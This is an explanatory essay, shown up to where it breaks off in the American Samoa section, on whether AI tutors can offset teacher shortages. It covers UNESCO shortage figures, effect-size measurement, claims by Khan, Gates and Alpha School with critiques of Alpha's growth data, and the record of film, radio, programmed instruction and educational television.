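# Whether AI Tutors Can Stand In for Scarce Teachers, and the Record of Earlier Classroom Technology

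## Teacher shortages, tutoring and how learning gains are measured

An AI tutor is a computer program that explains topics to a student, sets problems, answers questions and comments on the student's work. Governments, charities and technology companies have proposed such programs as a remedy for the worldwide shortage of trained teachers. Some people expect AI to supply teaching that children would otherwise never get. Sceptics expect another disappointment, because film, television, laptops and online courses were all promoted with similar promises. Others think AI works best as an aid to the teachers a country already has. People disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "shortage" for several different problems and "replace" for several different jobs.

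### The size and place of the shortage

The standard figures come from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education. On 5 October 2026, UNESCO and three partner organisations said the world would need 50 million additional teachers by 2030, with 44 million in primary and secondary schools and 6 million in pre-primary classes, according to Xinhua's *Global demand for additional teachers projected at 50 mln by 2030* (2026). The world has about 107 million teachers, according to a UNESCO figure in Free Press Journal's *UNESCO Warns Of Global Teacher Crisis, Says 50 Million More Teachers Needed* (2026). UNESCO's 2024 figure of 44 million left out pre-primary teachers, so the higher total does not mean that the shortage has grown since then.

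The most recent regional breakdown is in *Teachers Count* (2024), a fact sheet from the Teacher Task Force, an international alliance that works with UNESCO. The breakdown covers only primary and secondary schools.

| Region | Primary (millions) | Secondary (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.4 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| Southern Asia | 1.1 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Europe and Northern America | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
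| South-Eastern Asia | 3.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Eastern Asia | 0.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Central Asia | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Oceania | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for about a third of the total. Roughly 70% of the shortage is in secondary schools, where teachers usually have to know a particular subject well, so a country cannot fill the gap just by finding more adults to supervise children.

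The figure of 44 million is a recruitment target, not a count of classrooms now without a teacher. About 25.5 million of the recruits would replace teachers who leave the profession. The other 18.5 million would teach children who are not in school, and half of those posts are in sub-Saharan Africa. (Some 273 million children and young people were out of school in 2024, according to *Global Education Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), a summary of UNESCO's annual report by Education International, a federation of teachers' unions.) The share of lower-secondary teachers who leave in a year rose from 2.6% in 2018 to 8.4% in 2023, which the Teacher Task Force blames on low pay, heavy workloads and teachers' lack of a say in decisions. More than half of the projected need therefore comes from teachers leaving, and software can help with that part only if it makes the job more bearable.

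Vacancy counts are a narrower measure. allAfrica's *South Africa's Schools Are Losing Teachers Faster Than They Can Replace Them* (2026) reports 17,450 vacancies among South Africa's 389,286 public teaching posts at the end of January 2026, a rate of about 4%. Almost half of publicly employed teachers were 50 or older, and retirement is at 60, so the rate will probably rise.

### Three problems under one name

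Some children have no teacher because their village has no school or because nobody will take the teaching post. Whatever helps them has to do everything a teacher does, which includes providing lessons in order, checking work and having an adult keep the children safe and in the room. The obvious remedy is to hire a teacher, but where that fails, the children often get no teaching at all.

Other children are assigned a teacher who is absent or does not know the subject. Recruitment figures miss this problem because they still count a teacher who draws a salary but stays at home. Reducing absence requires supervision, better conditions or different incentives, while teachers with weak subject knowledge need training, or materials good enough to carry a lesson they could not have prepared alone. The closest thing to a worldwide measure is the share of teachers who hold their country's minimum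 qualifications. The Teacher Task Force puts it at 85% in primary schools and 84% in secondary schools, compared with 64% and 58% in sub-Saharan Africa. Its *Trends in the teaching profession* (2025) reports that the share of primary teachers who are trained fell from 94% to 79% in Northern Africa and Western Asia. Qualifications are only a rough proxy, because national standards differ and a certified teacher may still have a weak grasp of fractions.

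A competent teacher may also face a class too large for individual help. In a forty-minute lesson with sixty pupils, each child can have at most forty seconds of the teacher's individual attention, even if the teacher does nothing else. More teachers and smaller classes would help, as would grouping children by what they already know or giving them practice that adjusts to each child.

The published ratios do not separate a shortage of teachers from a lack of training. Sub-Saharan Africa had 60 primary pupils per trained teacher in 2023, against 26 worldwide, but that figure leaves out untrained teachers. Nicaragua has 198 secondary pupils per trained teacher, but only 18% of its secondary teachers hold the minimum qualifications. If both figures describe the same workforce, there are about 36 pupils per teacher of any kind, and the problem is training. Chad's primary schools have 90 pupils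 per trained teacher, and 64% of their teachers are qualified. The same calculation gives about 58 pupils per teacher, so Chad has too few teachers as well as too little training.

### What "replacing a teacher" can mean

Four claims go by this phrase, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

The most ambitious claim is that software can run a class without a teacher in a school that could have had one. The program chooses the material, explains it, sets the work and grades it, and any adult in the room only keeps order. This is justified only if the software does at least as well as the teacher it replaces.

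Where no teacher can be hired, an AI tutor has to do the same work as a teacher, but it only has to do better than no teacher or an untrained volunteer. Even a mediocre program may be a large improvement.

A different idea is that the class teacher stays and software gives students the one-to-one tutoring that schools cannot afford. The software then takes the place of a private tutor, whom most of the students never had.

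The most modest claim is that software can take over some of a teacher's tasks, such as marking, writing quizzes or drafting lesson plans, and leave the teacher free for the rest.

Economists would call technology a substitute when it does a teacher's work in place of the teacher, and a complement when it adds to that work or helps the teacher do it. Technology that runs a class alone or fills in for a vacant post is a substitute. Technology that takes over marking substitutes for the teacher in that task but complements the teacher's job as a whole, provided that the school does not cut staff in response. One-to-one tutoring software is a complement when students use it in addition to their lessons and a substitute when it replaces some of them.

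Computer-assisted learning is any software that gives students lessons or practice, with or without AI, such as a program that drills multiplication tables. An intelligent tutoring system uses a student's answers to estimate what the student knows, then chooses the next hint or problem from content that people wrote in advance. A language-model tutor is a chatbot built on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. It writes its explanations and feedback during the conversation, so it can answer unforeseen questions, but students may see explanations that no author has checked.

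### The standard deviation

Different studies use different tests, and a gain of five points on one test cannot be set directly against a gain of five points on another. Researchers therefore report gains in standard deviations (SD), a unit that stands for the typical spread of scores among students. The calculation, which the education researcher Matthew Kraft sets out in a widely used guide, *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (2020), is short:

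effect size = (average score with the programme − average score without it) ÷ SD of the scores

If students with a program score an average of 52 on a test, students without it score an average of 50, and the standard deviation (SD) is 10, the effect is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2 SD.

Gains measured in SD are easier to picture as percentiles. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves the median student, who scores higher than half of the comparison group, to about the 54th percentile. A gain of 0.26 SD moves that student to the 60th, and a gain of 2 SD, which the psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed for one-to-one tutoring in 1984, to the 98th. The same gain moves a student fewer percentiles near the ends of the curve, because fewer students have scores there. Kraft gives the example of a tutoring programme in Chicago high schools with an effect of 0.23 SD in mathematics, which moves a student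 from the 50th percentile to the 59th, but from the 10th to only the 15th.

Press releases often report effects in "months of learning". Analysts calculate this by dividing the effect by the amount that students typically gain in a year. Young children's scores rise much faster than teenagers' scores, so the same effect converts to very different amounts of time. If six-year-olds gain 1 SD a year in reading and sixteen-year-olds gain 0.2 SD, a program that adds 0.1 SD gives the younger children a tenth of a year and the older ones half a year, although both groups' scores rose by the same amount. As the typical yearly gain nears zero, the converted figure grows without limit. Yearly growth also includes what children learn at home and what comes with getting older, as Kraft points out, so "three extra months" need not match what a school teaches in three months. *Research Rigor Is Undermined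 by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019), from the American research institute RAND, compared four ways of translating effects for lay readers and found percentile changes the best and years of learning the worst.

Effect sizes in SD can also mislead, most of all in poor countries. An effect size is the gain divided by the spread of scores, so a tiny gain looks big when nearly every child in a sample reads almost nothing and the scores bunch together. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, compared a reading programme in Nigeria that reported an effect of 0.42 SD with one in Colombia that reported 0.17 SD. The Nigerian children had learned to sound out 1.5 more letters and read a third of a word more per minute. The Colombian children read eight more letters and five more words. When a study reports what children could do afterwards, that is more useful than the effect size.

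### What counts as a large effect

For decades researchers judged effect sizes by a rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen based these thresholds on a handful of laboratory experiments in social psychology, mostly on undergraduates. Programmes in real schools rarely produce effects of these sizes. Kraft cites a review of 141 large randomised trials, which assign a programme by chance so that later differences can be attributed to the programme. The average effect was 0.06 SD.

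Kraft reviewed nearly 750 randomised trials of education programmes and used their results to propose new thresholds for effect sizes. An effect below 0.05 SD is small, 0.05 to 0.19 is medium, and 0.20 or more is large. Center for Global Development researchers noted in a summary that the median effect was 0.1 SD and that only a tenth of effects were larger than 0.47 SD. Bloom's 2 SD is more than four times 0.47. In a later article, *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (2023), Kraft stressed that 36% of effects on standardised tests fell below 0.05 SD, and that researchers probably never submitted many other failures to journals.

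These thresholds should be applied to AI tutors with caution for two reasons. They come from trials in high-income countries, where students who did not get a programme usually still had a functioning school. They also exclude cost, which Kraft wants readers to weigh alongside the effect. A gain of 0.08 SD from software that costs a few dollars per child may be better value than 0.25 SD from human tutors, if the smaller gain holds up when a whole country adopts the software.

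### Why the same program can produce different numbers

A trial's result depends as much on what the other students received, called the comparison condition, as on the program. Suppose two schools try the same mathematics app. In one, the mathematics post has been vacant for a year and the comparison students spend the period unsupervised; the app shows a gain of 0.4 SD. In the other, the app replaces lessons from a good teacher, and the gain is zero. Both results are correct, but a ministry can use the first to help decide how to handle unfilled posts, not whether to dismiss teachers. Extra time can also affect the result. If students use the app after school while the comparison group goes home, the trial measures the combined effect of the app and the additional hour, and an hour with a workbook might have done as well.

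The kind of test can change the result just as much. A standardised test, such as a state examination, is broad and written independently of the programme. A researcher-made test is written for the study and is usually close to what the programme taught. If a programme spends a month on adding fractions, its students may do very well on a twenty-question test of adding fractions, but the same learning will barely show on a national mathematics examination where two questions in fifty involve fractions. Kraft reports that effects on researcher-made and specialised tests are often two to four times larger than effects on broad state tests. A narrow test can still show whether students learned what the programme set out to teach, but a gain of 0.4 SD on such a test and one of 0.1 SD on a state examination may come from equally good programmes.

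The effect of assignment is the average effect on everyone offered a programme, whether or not they used it. If a school gives a tutor to 100 students, 20 of them use it and gain 0.5 SD each, and the other 80 never log in, the effect of assignment is 0.1 SD. A company may prefer to report the 0.5. That figure is hard to trust if it is based on comparing users with non-users, because students who log in voluntarily tend to be more motivated and might have learned more anyway. The 0.1 is the relevant figure for a ministry buying licences for every child, because it will pay for all 100.

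Short studies can overstate or understate learning gains. Suppose students in a four-week fractions course lead a comparison group by 0.3 SD on a test at the end of the course. A year later, the comparison group has covered fractions too, and the lead has shrunk to 0.05 SD. A study that ended with the course would have reported the larger figure. Kraft finds that effects are generally larger straight after a programme ends than months or years later. Short studies may also test students while a new device is still exciting. But a few weeks may be too short for a slow, cumulative gain to appear on a broad examination, so a null result from a short trial with a standardised test is weaker evidence of failure than it looks.

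## The case that AI can supply the missing teaching

Optimists start from the benefits of private tutoring. A tutor who works with one child can see where the child went wrong, explain the point another way and move on only once the child understands. Few families can afford that. Optimists argue that if a language model can do the same for any child with a phone, the countries that cannot recruit enough teachers have the most to gain.

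### The argument and its premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Individual tutoring is the most effective teaching known.
2. It is scarce because every hour of it takes an hour of a skilled adult's time.
3. A language model can now do much of what a tutor does, such as explaining, asking questions and responding to a student's working.
4. Once the software exists, each further student costs almost nothing.
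5. Many children would otherwise have no competent teacher.

The first four points only support giving students a tutor in addition to school, so a government could accept them and still keep every teacher it has. The argument addresses teacher shortages only if many children have no competent teacher. A tutor would then be worth having for a child whom nobody else was going to teach, even if Bloom's figure of 2 SD were ten times too high.

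The argument also depends on students using the tutor. A human tutor arrives at an agreed time and notices when the child has stopped listening, whereas software usually does nothing until the child opens it.

Different evidence bears on each premise:

| Premise | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Tutoring is the most effective teaching known | The measured effects of human tutors, and how close software comes to them |
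| Tutoring is scarce because of human labour | The record of film, television and computers, which also promised more teaching without more teachers |
| A language model can do much of a tutor's work | Trials of language-model tutors |
| Each further student costs almost nothing | Costs and results when a whole country adopts a program |
| Many children have no competent teacher | Programmes in schools where teachers are absent or poorly trained |
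| Students will use the tutor | Usage records from schools that have one |

Some optimists extend the point about missing teachers to rich countries. Carl Hendrick, a learning scientist at the American private-school network Alpha School, argues in Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* that most children don't get a good teacher anyway. Teaching quality often varies more within a school than between schools, and Hendrick thinks the public would never accept such variation among doctors or dentists. "You can't scale good teaching," he says, whereas a company can update its software in every classroom at once.

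But if the teachers in a school range from weak to excellent, replacing all of them with a middling program helps the weak teachers' pupils and harms the excellent teachers' pupils. Hendrick's argument supports using software only where the teacher is worse than the program, and the school would have to know which classrooms those are. A faulty lesson in the software would also reach every classroom at once.

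### Who has promised an AI tutor

Sal Khan, founder of the free online-lesson charity Khan Academy, gave the best-known version of the argument in a TED talk in April 2023. According to Khan Academy's *Sal Khan's 2023 TED Talk*, he said AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen". He promised every student a personal tutor and every teacher an AI assistant, basing this on Bloom's claim. He also demonstrated Khan Academy's chatbot, Khanmigo, which The Singju Post's introduction to its transcript of the talk describes as an academic coach, a careers adviser and a way for students to talk with historical figures. Khan later wrote *Brave New Words*, which College Board's podcast interview *Sal Khan* introduces as a book about the future of AI in education.

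Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told a conference in the same month that AI would eventually "be as good a tutor as any human ever could". GeekWire reported that he also warned investors to expect far more financial failures than successes at first, as with internet companies around 2000. By February 2025 he was predicting that great tutoring would become free and commonplace within a decade. He said this in a television interview reported by NBC DFW, adding that people would no longer be needed "for most things". In the transcript in Grabien's *Bill Gates*, he gives a great teacher as one of two examples of rare expertise, and he expects AI to relieve shortages of professionals such as doctors.

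Governments followed. In December 2025 El Salvador and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that they would bring tutoring by the chatbot Grok to more than a million students in over 5,000 public schools within two years. President Nayib Bukele said in the announcement that nations can "leapfrog directly to the top" (xAI, 2025). Britain made a narrower promise in January 2026. The UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* says that tutoring software will be available to schools by the end of 2027 and that up to 450,000 pupils a year could benefit, all of them in the middle years of secondary school and poor enough to receive free school meals.

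Other national agreements cover less than they may seem to. Singer (2026) describes an agreement to supply a version of ChatGPT to 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan, which does not directly provide anything to pupils.

Most of these promises leave the teacher in place. Khan wants to give teachers an assistant, xAI calls teachers "collaborative partners", and the British government says its tools will complement face-to-face teaching, not replace it. Gates's forecast is vaguer, but a world where people are unnecessary for most things presumably needs fewer teachers. These assurances matter in a school that has teachers, but they are little help when a post is vacant, because there is no teaching for the software to complement and someone has to decide whether to let it run the class.

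### How Alpha School works

Alpha School has gone furthest towards running a school on software. It opened in Austin, Texas, in 2014 and had 46 schools by November 2026, according to *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?* (Krudy and Miller). *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reports that it has about 1,500 students and charges up to $75,000 a year. Its principal, the software billionaire Joe Liemandt, put $1 billion into the school and its platform, aiming to reach a billion students, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026).

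Alpha School tells parents that students can finish their academic work in two hours a day and spend the rest learning practical skills. CBS News' *This teacherless school says AI can teach students* describes a Chicago campus where students sit down at laptops at nine and work through mathematics, reading, writing, language and science. They spend afternoons in workshops on subjects such as public speaking and starting a business.

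The most detailed account of the mornings is a parent's long review on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2025). The platform gave each child eight to twelve short lessons a day, typically a video followed by problems, and brought old topics back at intervals so children would not forget them. A child who kept making mistakes booked a video call with a human coach, often in Brazil. Breaks and a morning meeting stretched the "two hours" to about three and a half. At the parent's campus, children who scored at least 80% on a lesson's problems earned tokens worth ten cents each, up to about $2 a day, to spend on toys and other prizes.

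The adults in Alpha's classrooms, called guides, motivate students but do not plan lessons or mark homework. The same review reports about five students per guide and salaries of $60,000 to $150,000. At that ratio, Alpha would employ twelve guides for the 60 primary pupils who share one trained teacher in sub-Saharan Africa. A country could copy this model only if it could find and pay that many adults, so the model might help where capable adults are plentiful but few of them know algebra.

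How much of this is AI is also less clear than the publicity suggests. When the parent wrote the review, children did most of their work on IXL, a practice program common in ordinary American schools, and none of the software they used was generative AI. Alpha introduced a new platform, TimeBack, in the 2025–26 school year. MacKenzie Price, who co-founded the school, told Krudy and Miller that TimeBack provides personalised lesson plans and assessments, "not chatbots". Hendrick says it records details such as whether a student paused over a question or guessed, and builds a profile of the student over months.

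Alpha uses AI to write lessons. According to internal documents in 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs*, faulty lessons sometimes did "more harm than good". An Alpha spokesperson told Scientific American that Hendrick's team spends its days looking for such weaknesses.

### What Alpha's growth figures measure

Alpha's best-known claim is that its students learn 2.6 times as fast as their peers. The figure comes from MAP Growth, a test that adjusts its questions to each student's answers and that many American schools use up to three times a year. Alpha divides each student's gain by the typical gain of students who began with a similar score. In *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) gives the example of a third grader with average reading scores who might be expected to gain 7 points between autumn and winter. If the child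 gains 14, Alpha counts that as "2x growth".

Like "months of learning," these multiples are flawed because they become enormous where students typically gain very little. A ninth grader at the 90th percentile in reading usually gains 0.23 points between autumn and spring. One who gains 2 points, which Piper considers ordinary random variation, has grown almost nine times as fast as expected. Averaging that student's growth with that of one who made the usual gain makes the pair appear to be learning nearly five times as fast as their peers.

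The latest figures are in Alpha School's *Alpha’s Mid-Year Report Card Is In. Here’s What the Data Actually Says*, which is mostly analysis by two chatbots, Gemini and Claude, of scores the principal gave them. Average scores were at or near the 99th percentile in almost every grade, and gains in mathematics ranged from 1.7 to 5 times the national average. One of the highest multiples came from eleventh grade, where students gained 10 points against a norm of 2. The small norm partly explains that multiple, but 42 kindergarten children also gained an average of 22 points in mathematics, far too much to attribute to chance.

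Piper also reports that Alpha gives students prizes for good MAP results. If students try harder on the winter test than on the autumn one, some of the measured growth reflects extra effort rather than learning.

Fewer than half of Alpha's students (42%) met its goal of double growth in both mathematics and reading, according to internal data that the New York Times obtained and Arshad summarises. About half of students in kindergarten to eighth grade missed the goal in mathematics. Among students who began at or below the national median in mathematics, only 37% reached it by winter. These shares are still high by national standards. Half of American students exceed the typical gain for their starting score, so fewer than half would double it in one subject, and fewer still in two. But Alpha advertises double growth as what a student can expect.

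### Selection and motivation

Families who can pay $40,000 or more a year tend to have children who would do well in most schools. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the MAP tests, told Scientific American that Alpha's scores may reflect who attends the school rather than what happens there.

An Alpha parent gives a good answer to the simplest form of this objection in a comment on Five Twelve Thirteen's *Alpha School's Secret Sauce*, a blog post by a public-school teacher. The parent's daughter began the year at the 97th percentile in mathematics and gained 17 points by winter, while students with the same starting score typically gained 7. The parent argues that selection can explain a child's high starting score, but not why the child then gains more than others who started with the same score.

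This accounts for differences in starting scores but not for differences in motivation and help at home, which affect how fast children learn from then on. A fairer test would compare Alpha students' progress with their own progress before they joined, as the teacher who wrote the post suggests.

Alpha's admission rules make the problem worse. The mathematics educator Dan Meyer reports in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?* that applicants spend a trial day at the school, must have no past suspension or expulsion for behaviour, and must function "within a typical range of ability and independence". But an Alpha employee says the school takes everyone who can pay, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 388*. An article published by Alpha School answers the "rich kids" objection by pointing to a campus that charges $15,000, still far more than most families could pay.

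Even if Alpha's students do learn faster because of the school, the software may not be the reason. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer reports that children in a home-school pilot, who had the same program without the guides and rewards, grew at about the normal rate. That is respectable for two hours a day, but well short of 2.6 times the normal rate. The teacher at Five Twelve Thirteen points to Alpha's published results after it replaced its old software with TimeBack, a platform that reportedly cost more than $100 million. Average growth was about 2.5 times the norm in mathematics and 2.8 in reading, much the same as before. The teacher concludes that motivation accounts for most of the growth. The Alpha parent replies that TimeBack was new and full of bugs, and that gains get harder as students approach the top of the scale. Both could be right, and the averages are rough because the teacher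 had only the figures for each grade.

### Results with less selected students

Alpha has tried its model on students who are more like the rest of the population. By spring 2026 it had applied to open publicly funded charter schools in at least ten states, and only Arizona had agreed, The Texas Tribune reports. Unbound Academy, an online school for grades 4 to 8, opened there in autumn 2025. It is free and cannot choose its students as Alpha does. Meyer compared its first state test results with the targets in its application:

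| Share of students proficient | Expected starting level | First-year target | First-year result | Arizona average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34% | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| English | 40% | 65% | 28% | 42% |

Meyer acknowledges that Unbound's students may have started further behind than expected in the application. The school also claims 2.8 times normal growth on MAP, according to the education blogger Joanne Jacobs. Fast growth and low proficiency are compatible if students began very far behind, but Alpha's leaders set the proficiency targets themselves, and the school missed them by a wide margin. Unbound is a weaker version of the model because it teaches online and planned for about 20 students per guide, but a poor country would be more likely to get this version than the one with five students per guide.

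Texas Preparatory School, a struggling charter school in Austin, also adopted Alpha's platform. An Alpha leader told state officials that 50% to 60% of its students then passed state exams. The Texas Tribune examined the state's published figures, which contradict that claim. The pass rate rose from 19% to 21%, while the share of students working at grade level fell from 10% to zero. The school was a hard place to succeed because it already faced possible closure when the partnership began.

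The evidence from Brownsville, a poor city on the Mexican border where Alpha charges $10,000, is harder to interpret. According to Astral Codex Ten, the first students arrived more than a year behind national standards in 2022 and passed the national average within nine months. CNN saw records from the following school year in which about half a dozen families complained about the teaching and their children's anxiety. A parent quoted in Astral Codex Ten says 85% of the low-income students who started in 2022 have since left. If so, later averages mostly reflect the children who stayed. Alpha says CNN's reporting and a similar article in Wired are inaccurate, but it declined to share its evidence with The Texas Tribune, citing children's privacy.

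Better evidence may come from ordinary public schools, where more than 2,600 students in Texas and South Carolina now use the platform. Houston is trying it in two schools. Arshad reports that the district's superintendent wants to keep AI as one of its tools but says students spent more time on the apps than planned, which left less time for other activities. No outside researcher has yet verified Alpha's figures. Libby Hills, who advises the British government on AI in education, told Krudy and Miller that Alpha is trying something interesting but "the evidence hasn't caught up with the claims yet".

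### Why earlier failures might not repeat

Optimists argue that AI tutors, unlike television lessons, online courses and other earlier classroom technology, can hold an open conversation about a student's own reasoning. Films and broadcasts could deliver a lesson but could not check whether students had followed it. Practice software could mark answers right or wrong, and intelligent tutoring systems could also respond to mistakes, but only those their designers had foreseen.

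Suppose a girl writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A quiz program marks the answer wrong and shows her the right one. A language-model tutor can prompt her to explain her steps, which would show that she added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. It can then point out that 2/5 is less than the 1/2 she started with, and prompt her to consider whether adding something should make a number smaller. It can respond to odd replies too, without anyone having to write the exchange in advance. A good human tutor works in much the same way.

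This is a strong answer if earlier machines failed because they could not respond to students. It is weaker if they failed because students were bored, schools had no electricity or teachers left the equipment unused, since chatbots can fail for the same reasons. Alpha's results do not settle the matter, because the school reported growth of 2.6 times before its students used any generative AI, and Price says its current lessons are not chatbots. Hendrick expects models trained on children's misconceptions in five or ten years, and compares the task to training a self-driving car on every wobbling cyclist it might meet.

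## The sceptics' case and the record from film to the first teaching computers

Sceptics point out that people have promised much the same of earlier machines. The best-known version of their argument comes from Larry Cuban, a historian of education at Stanford University. *Teachers and Machines* (Cuban, 1986) describes a cycle in the history of classroom film, radio and television. People who mostly do not teach make extravagant claims for a new device, and researchers lend the claims some credibility. Teachers then use the device very little, and the disappointed reformers blame them. Cuban added in Education Week (1992) that few of the machines reached classrooms, that teachers grew frustrated because they could not get them, and that studies found only small effects on learning. In a later interview, Cuban and Jandrić discuss two new versions of the cycle that Cuban saw under way.

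Cuban thinks the cycle repeats because reformers misunderstand classrooms. A teacher has to keep thirty children in order, get through a syllabus and finish when the bell rings. Textbooks and chalkboards are simple and flexible enough to help with all of this, but Cuban argues that the machines mostly were not. He found that teachers do change their methods when a device helps them do something they had already decided to do better. In Education Week (1996), he suggested that reformers "have it backward" when they blame teachers, since the reformers' own inflated claims and ignorance of classrooms may explain why so few teachers use the machines seriously.

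Audrey Watters, who writes about the history of education technology, makes a similar case about automated teaching. Her book *Teaching Machines* (2021) traces "personalised learning" back to mechanical devices from the 1920s and 1950s, whose inventors also wanted every child to work at their own pace.

Sceptics argue from these past cases that AI tutors will probably disappoint too. Earlier machines came with similar promises, but schools used them little or gained little from them. The reasons lay in how schools work, and AI tutors are going into the same schools. The argument is weaker if the earlier machines had faults that AI tutors lack, or if some of them worked. The choice of cases also leaves out some successes. Cuban notes that whole-class teaching and worksheets were once innovations. They succeeded so completely that nobody now counts them among the technologies that were going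 to transform schools.

### Film and radio

Thomas Edison made the prediction that sceptics quote most often. Cuban quotes him as saying in 1922 that film would revolutionise education and "supplant largely, if not entirely, the use of textbooks" within a few years. The quotation is genuine. *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions*, a post on the history blog Muninn, traces it to an article from November 1922 and a shorter version from the month before. Edison made many such forecasts. He told an interviewer in 1913 that schools would soon have no use for books, and in a passage dated 1921 in *The Diary and Sundry Observations of Thomas Alva Edison* (1948), he predicted that textbooks would be the main medium of teaching for only another ten years.

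Some people later turned this into a prediction about teachers. A writer in The Educational Screen, a magazine about film in schools, complained that others had "twisted" Edison's words. The writer knew of no direct quotation in which Edison said that film would replace teachers. *Edison touts educational films in The New York Times* points out that Edison also had a large financial stake in film. Cuban found that teachers showed films infrequently, and textbooks survived.

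American radio followed the same course. Cuban reports that a six-year study concluded in 1943 that radio "remains a stepchild in education", although it had spread quickly in homes. Schools in other countries used radio much more, so its limited use in American schools was not inevitable. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Instructional Media*, a 1973 research survey by Jamison, Suppes and Wells, reports that 47% of Japan's primary schools regularly used radio broadcasts in 1958, and that more than 90% of Australian schools received some radio lessons in 1960. British broadcasters worked with class teachers and concentrated on subjects that children might otherwise have missed, such as music and foreign languages, which may be why radio lasted longer there than in America.

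Some of the best evidence for radio comes from music lessons in Wisconsin in the late 1930s, where most of the teachers could not teach music. Researchers compared 12 classes that followed a weekly 25-minute broadcast and practised between broadcasts with 8 similar classes whose teachers pursued the same aims without the radio. After 15 weeks, the radio classes were better at reading music at sight and recognising rhythms, and the two groups did equally well at musical dictation. The comparison was not randomised, and six other radio series in the same project had less favourable results. Still, the broadcasts seem to have supplied knowledge that the teachers lacked, while the teachers managed the classes.

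### Teaching machines and programmed instruction

Films and broadcasts gave every student the same lesson at the same speed. In the 1920s Sidney Pressey, a psychologist at Ohio State University, built a machine that showed a multiple-choice question in a small window. The student pressed one of four keys, and in teaching mode the machine moved on only after the student pressed the right one. Students could test and drill themselves on it, but they had to learn the material somewhere else first.

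In the 1950s the Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner designed a machine to do the teaching as well. Skinner believed that people learn when a reward closely follows a correct response, and that a teacher with a full class could not respond to each child quickly enough. His method, programmed instruction, works as follows:

1. An author breaks a subject into hundreds of very small steps, called frames.
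2. Each frame gives a little information and asks for a response. For example: "In the fraction 3/4, the bottom number, 4, is the denominator. In 2/5, the denominator is ___."
3. The student writes an answer, then moves a lever to uncover the correct one.
4. The next frame builds on the last and gives fewer hints: "In 7/9, the number 9 is the ___."

The steps are small enough for students to answer almost every frame correctly, and Skinner regarded being right as the reward. Students work at their own pace, but in the simplest programs they all read the same frames in the same order. A confused student sees the right answer but gets no new explanation.

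Programmed instruction did not need a machine, and many students used it in printed books. It worked at least as well as ordinary teaching. Jamison and colleagues report that, of 36 comparisons in a 1964 review by Wilbur Schramm, a communications researcher at Stanford, 17 favoured programmed instruction, one favoured ordinary teaching and 18 found no significant difference. Students also finished sooner with programmed instruction in several of the studies.

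Results depended heavily on who wrote the frames. In an experiment with more than 4,000 economics students at 48 colleges and universities, one group skipped about three weeks of lectures and read a programmed text instead. Students who used the better of two texts did about as well as those who attended the lectures, and spent much less time. But when students read the worse text in addition to their normal course, their results suffered.

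Students could therefore learn from programmed instruction, and its failure may have owed more to boredom. Students generally liked the programs, but three studies of programmed mathematics found that interest fell over time.

### Television lessons

Television was the first of these technologies that governments adopted on a large scale because they lacked trained teachers. According to Cuban, even in the United States the Ford Foundation paid for early school television partly to relieve a teacher shortage caused by rising enrolment. Researchers also tested television more than the other machines. Schramm and a colleague collected 421 comparisons of televised and ordinary teaching. Jamison and colleagues report that 308 found no significant difference, 63 favoured television and 50 favoured ordinary teaching.

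These results gave a school with good teachers little reason to buy television, but they were encouraging for a country that lacked teachers. Schramm's review also covered nine comparisons between teaching by television and no teaching at all, and the television students did better in all nine.

The figures do not prove that television was as good as a teacher, because a weak experiment can miss a real difference. Another reviewer examined 250 comparisons and found only 10 that fully met his standards. None of the 10 showed a significant difference, but Jamison and colleagues suspect that strict experiments made such a result unlikely. To keep everything else the same, researchers usually televised an ordinary lesson and made little use of what television could do that a teacher could not.

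### American Samoa

American Samoa, a US territory in the Pacific, relied on television for teaching more heavily than almost anywhere else. When H. Rex Lee became governor in 1961, none of its teachers held a mainland teaching certificate. A test in 1967 found that elementary teachers could read only slightly better than their pupils. Lee chose television, and officials never seriously considered training the teachers better or replacing them with Americans, according to Hack Education (2015), Watters's website. When the service opened in October 1964, Time magazine reported that the islands had turned their whole school system over to television. President Lyndon Johnson visited two years later and said that Samoan children were learning "twice as fast as they once did".

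Studio teachers, mostly from the American mainland, presented the core of each lesson, and Samoan teachers did the rest. In September 1965 a class in grade 7 or 8 spent ten minutes preparing for mathematics, watched a 20-minute broadcast and then did 25 minutes of follow-up work. English, science and social studies followed a similar pattern, so students watched for about two hours a day. Class teachers received exact directions for what to do before, during and after each broadcast. At two o'clock, once the children had left, the teachers watched a training programme.

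The consultants who recommended television had wanted at least a year of planning for the new curriculum, but Lee was in a hurry. Only four of 26 new schools were ready when broadcasting began. Each studio teacher had to produce 10 to 15 programmes a week, and worksheets often reached classrooms long after the lesson.

Teaching in English made matters worse. The consultants had also advised schools to teach children to read in Samoan first, with English as a second language. Schools instead taught in English after third grade, although most children spoke Samoan at home. A science teacher on screen could not use a word until the English course for that grade had introduced it. Class teachers could not spend longer on a topic their pupils had not understood, because the next broadcast would start on schedule.

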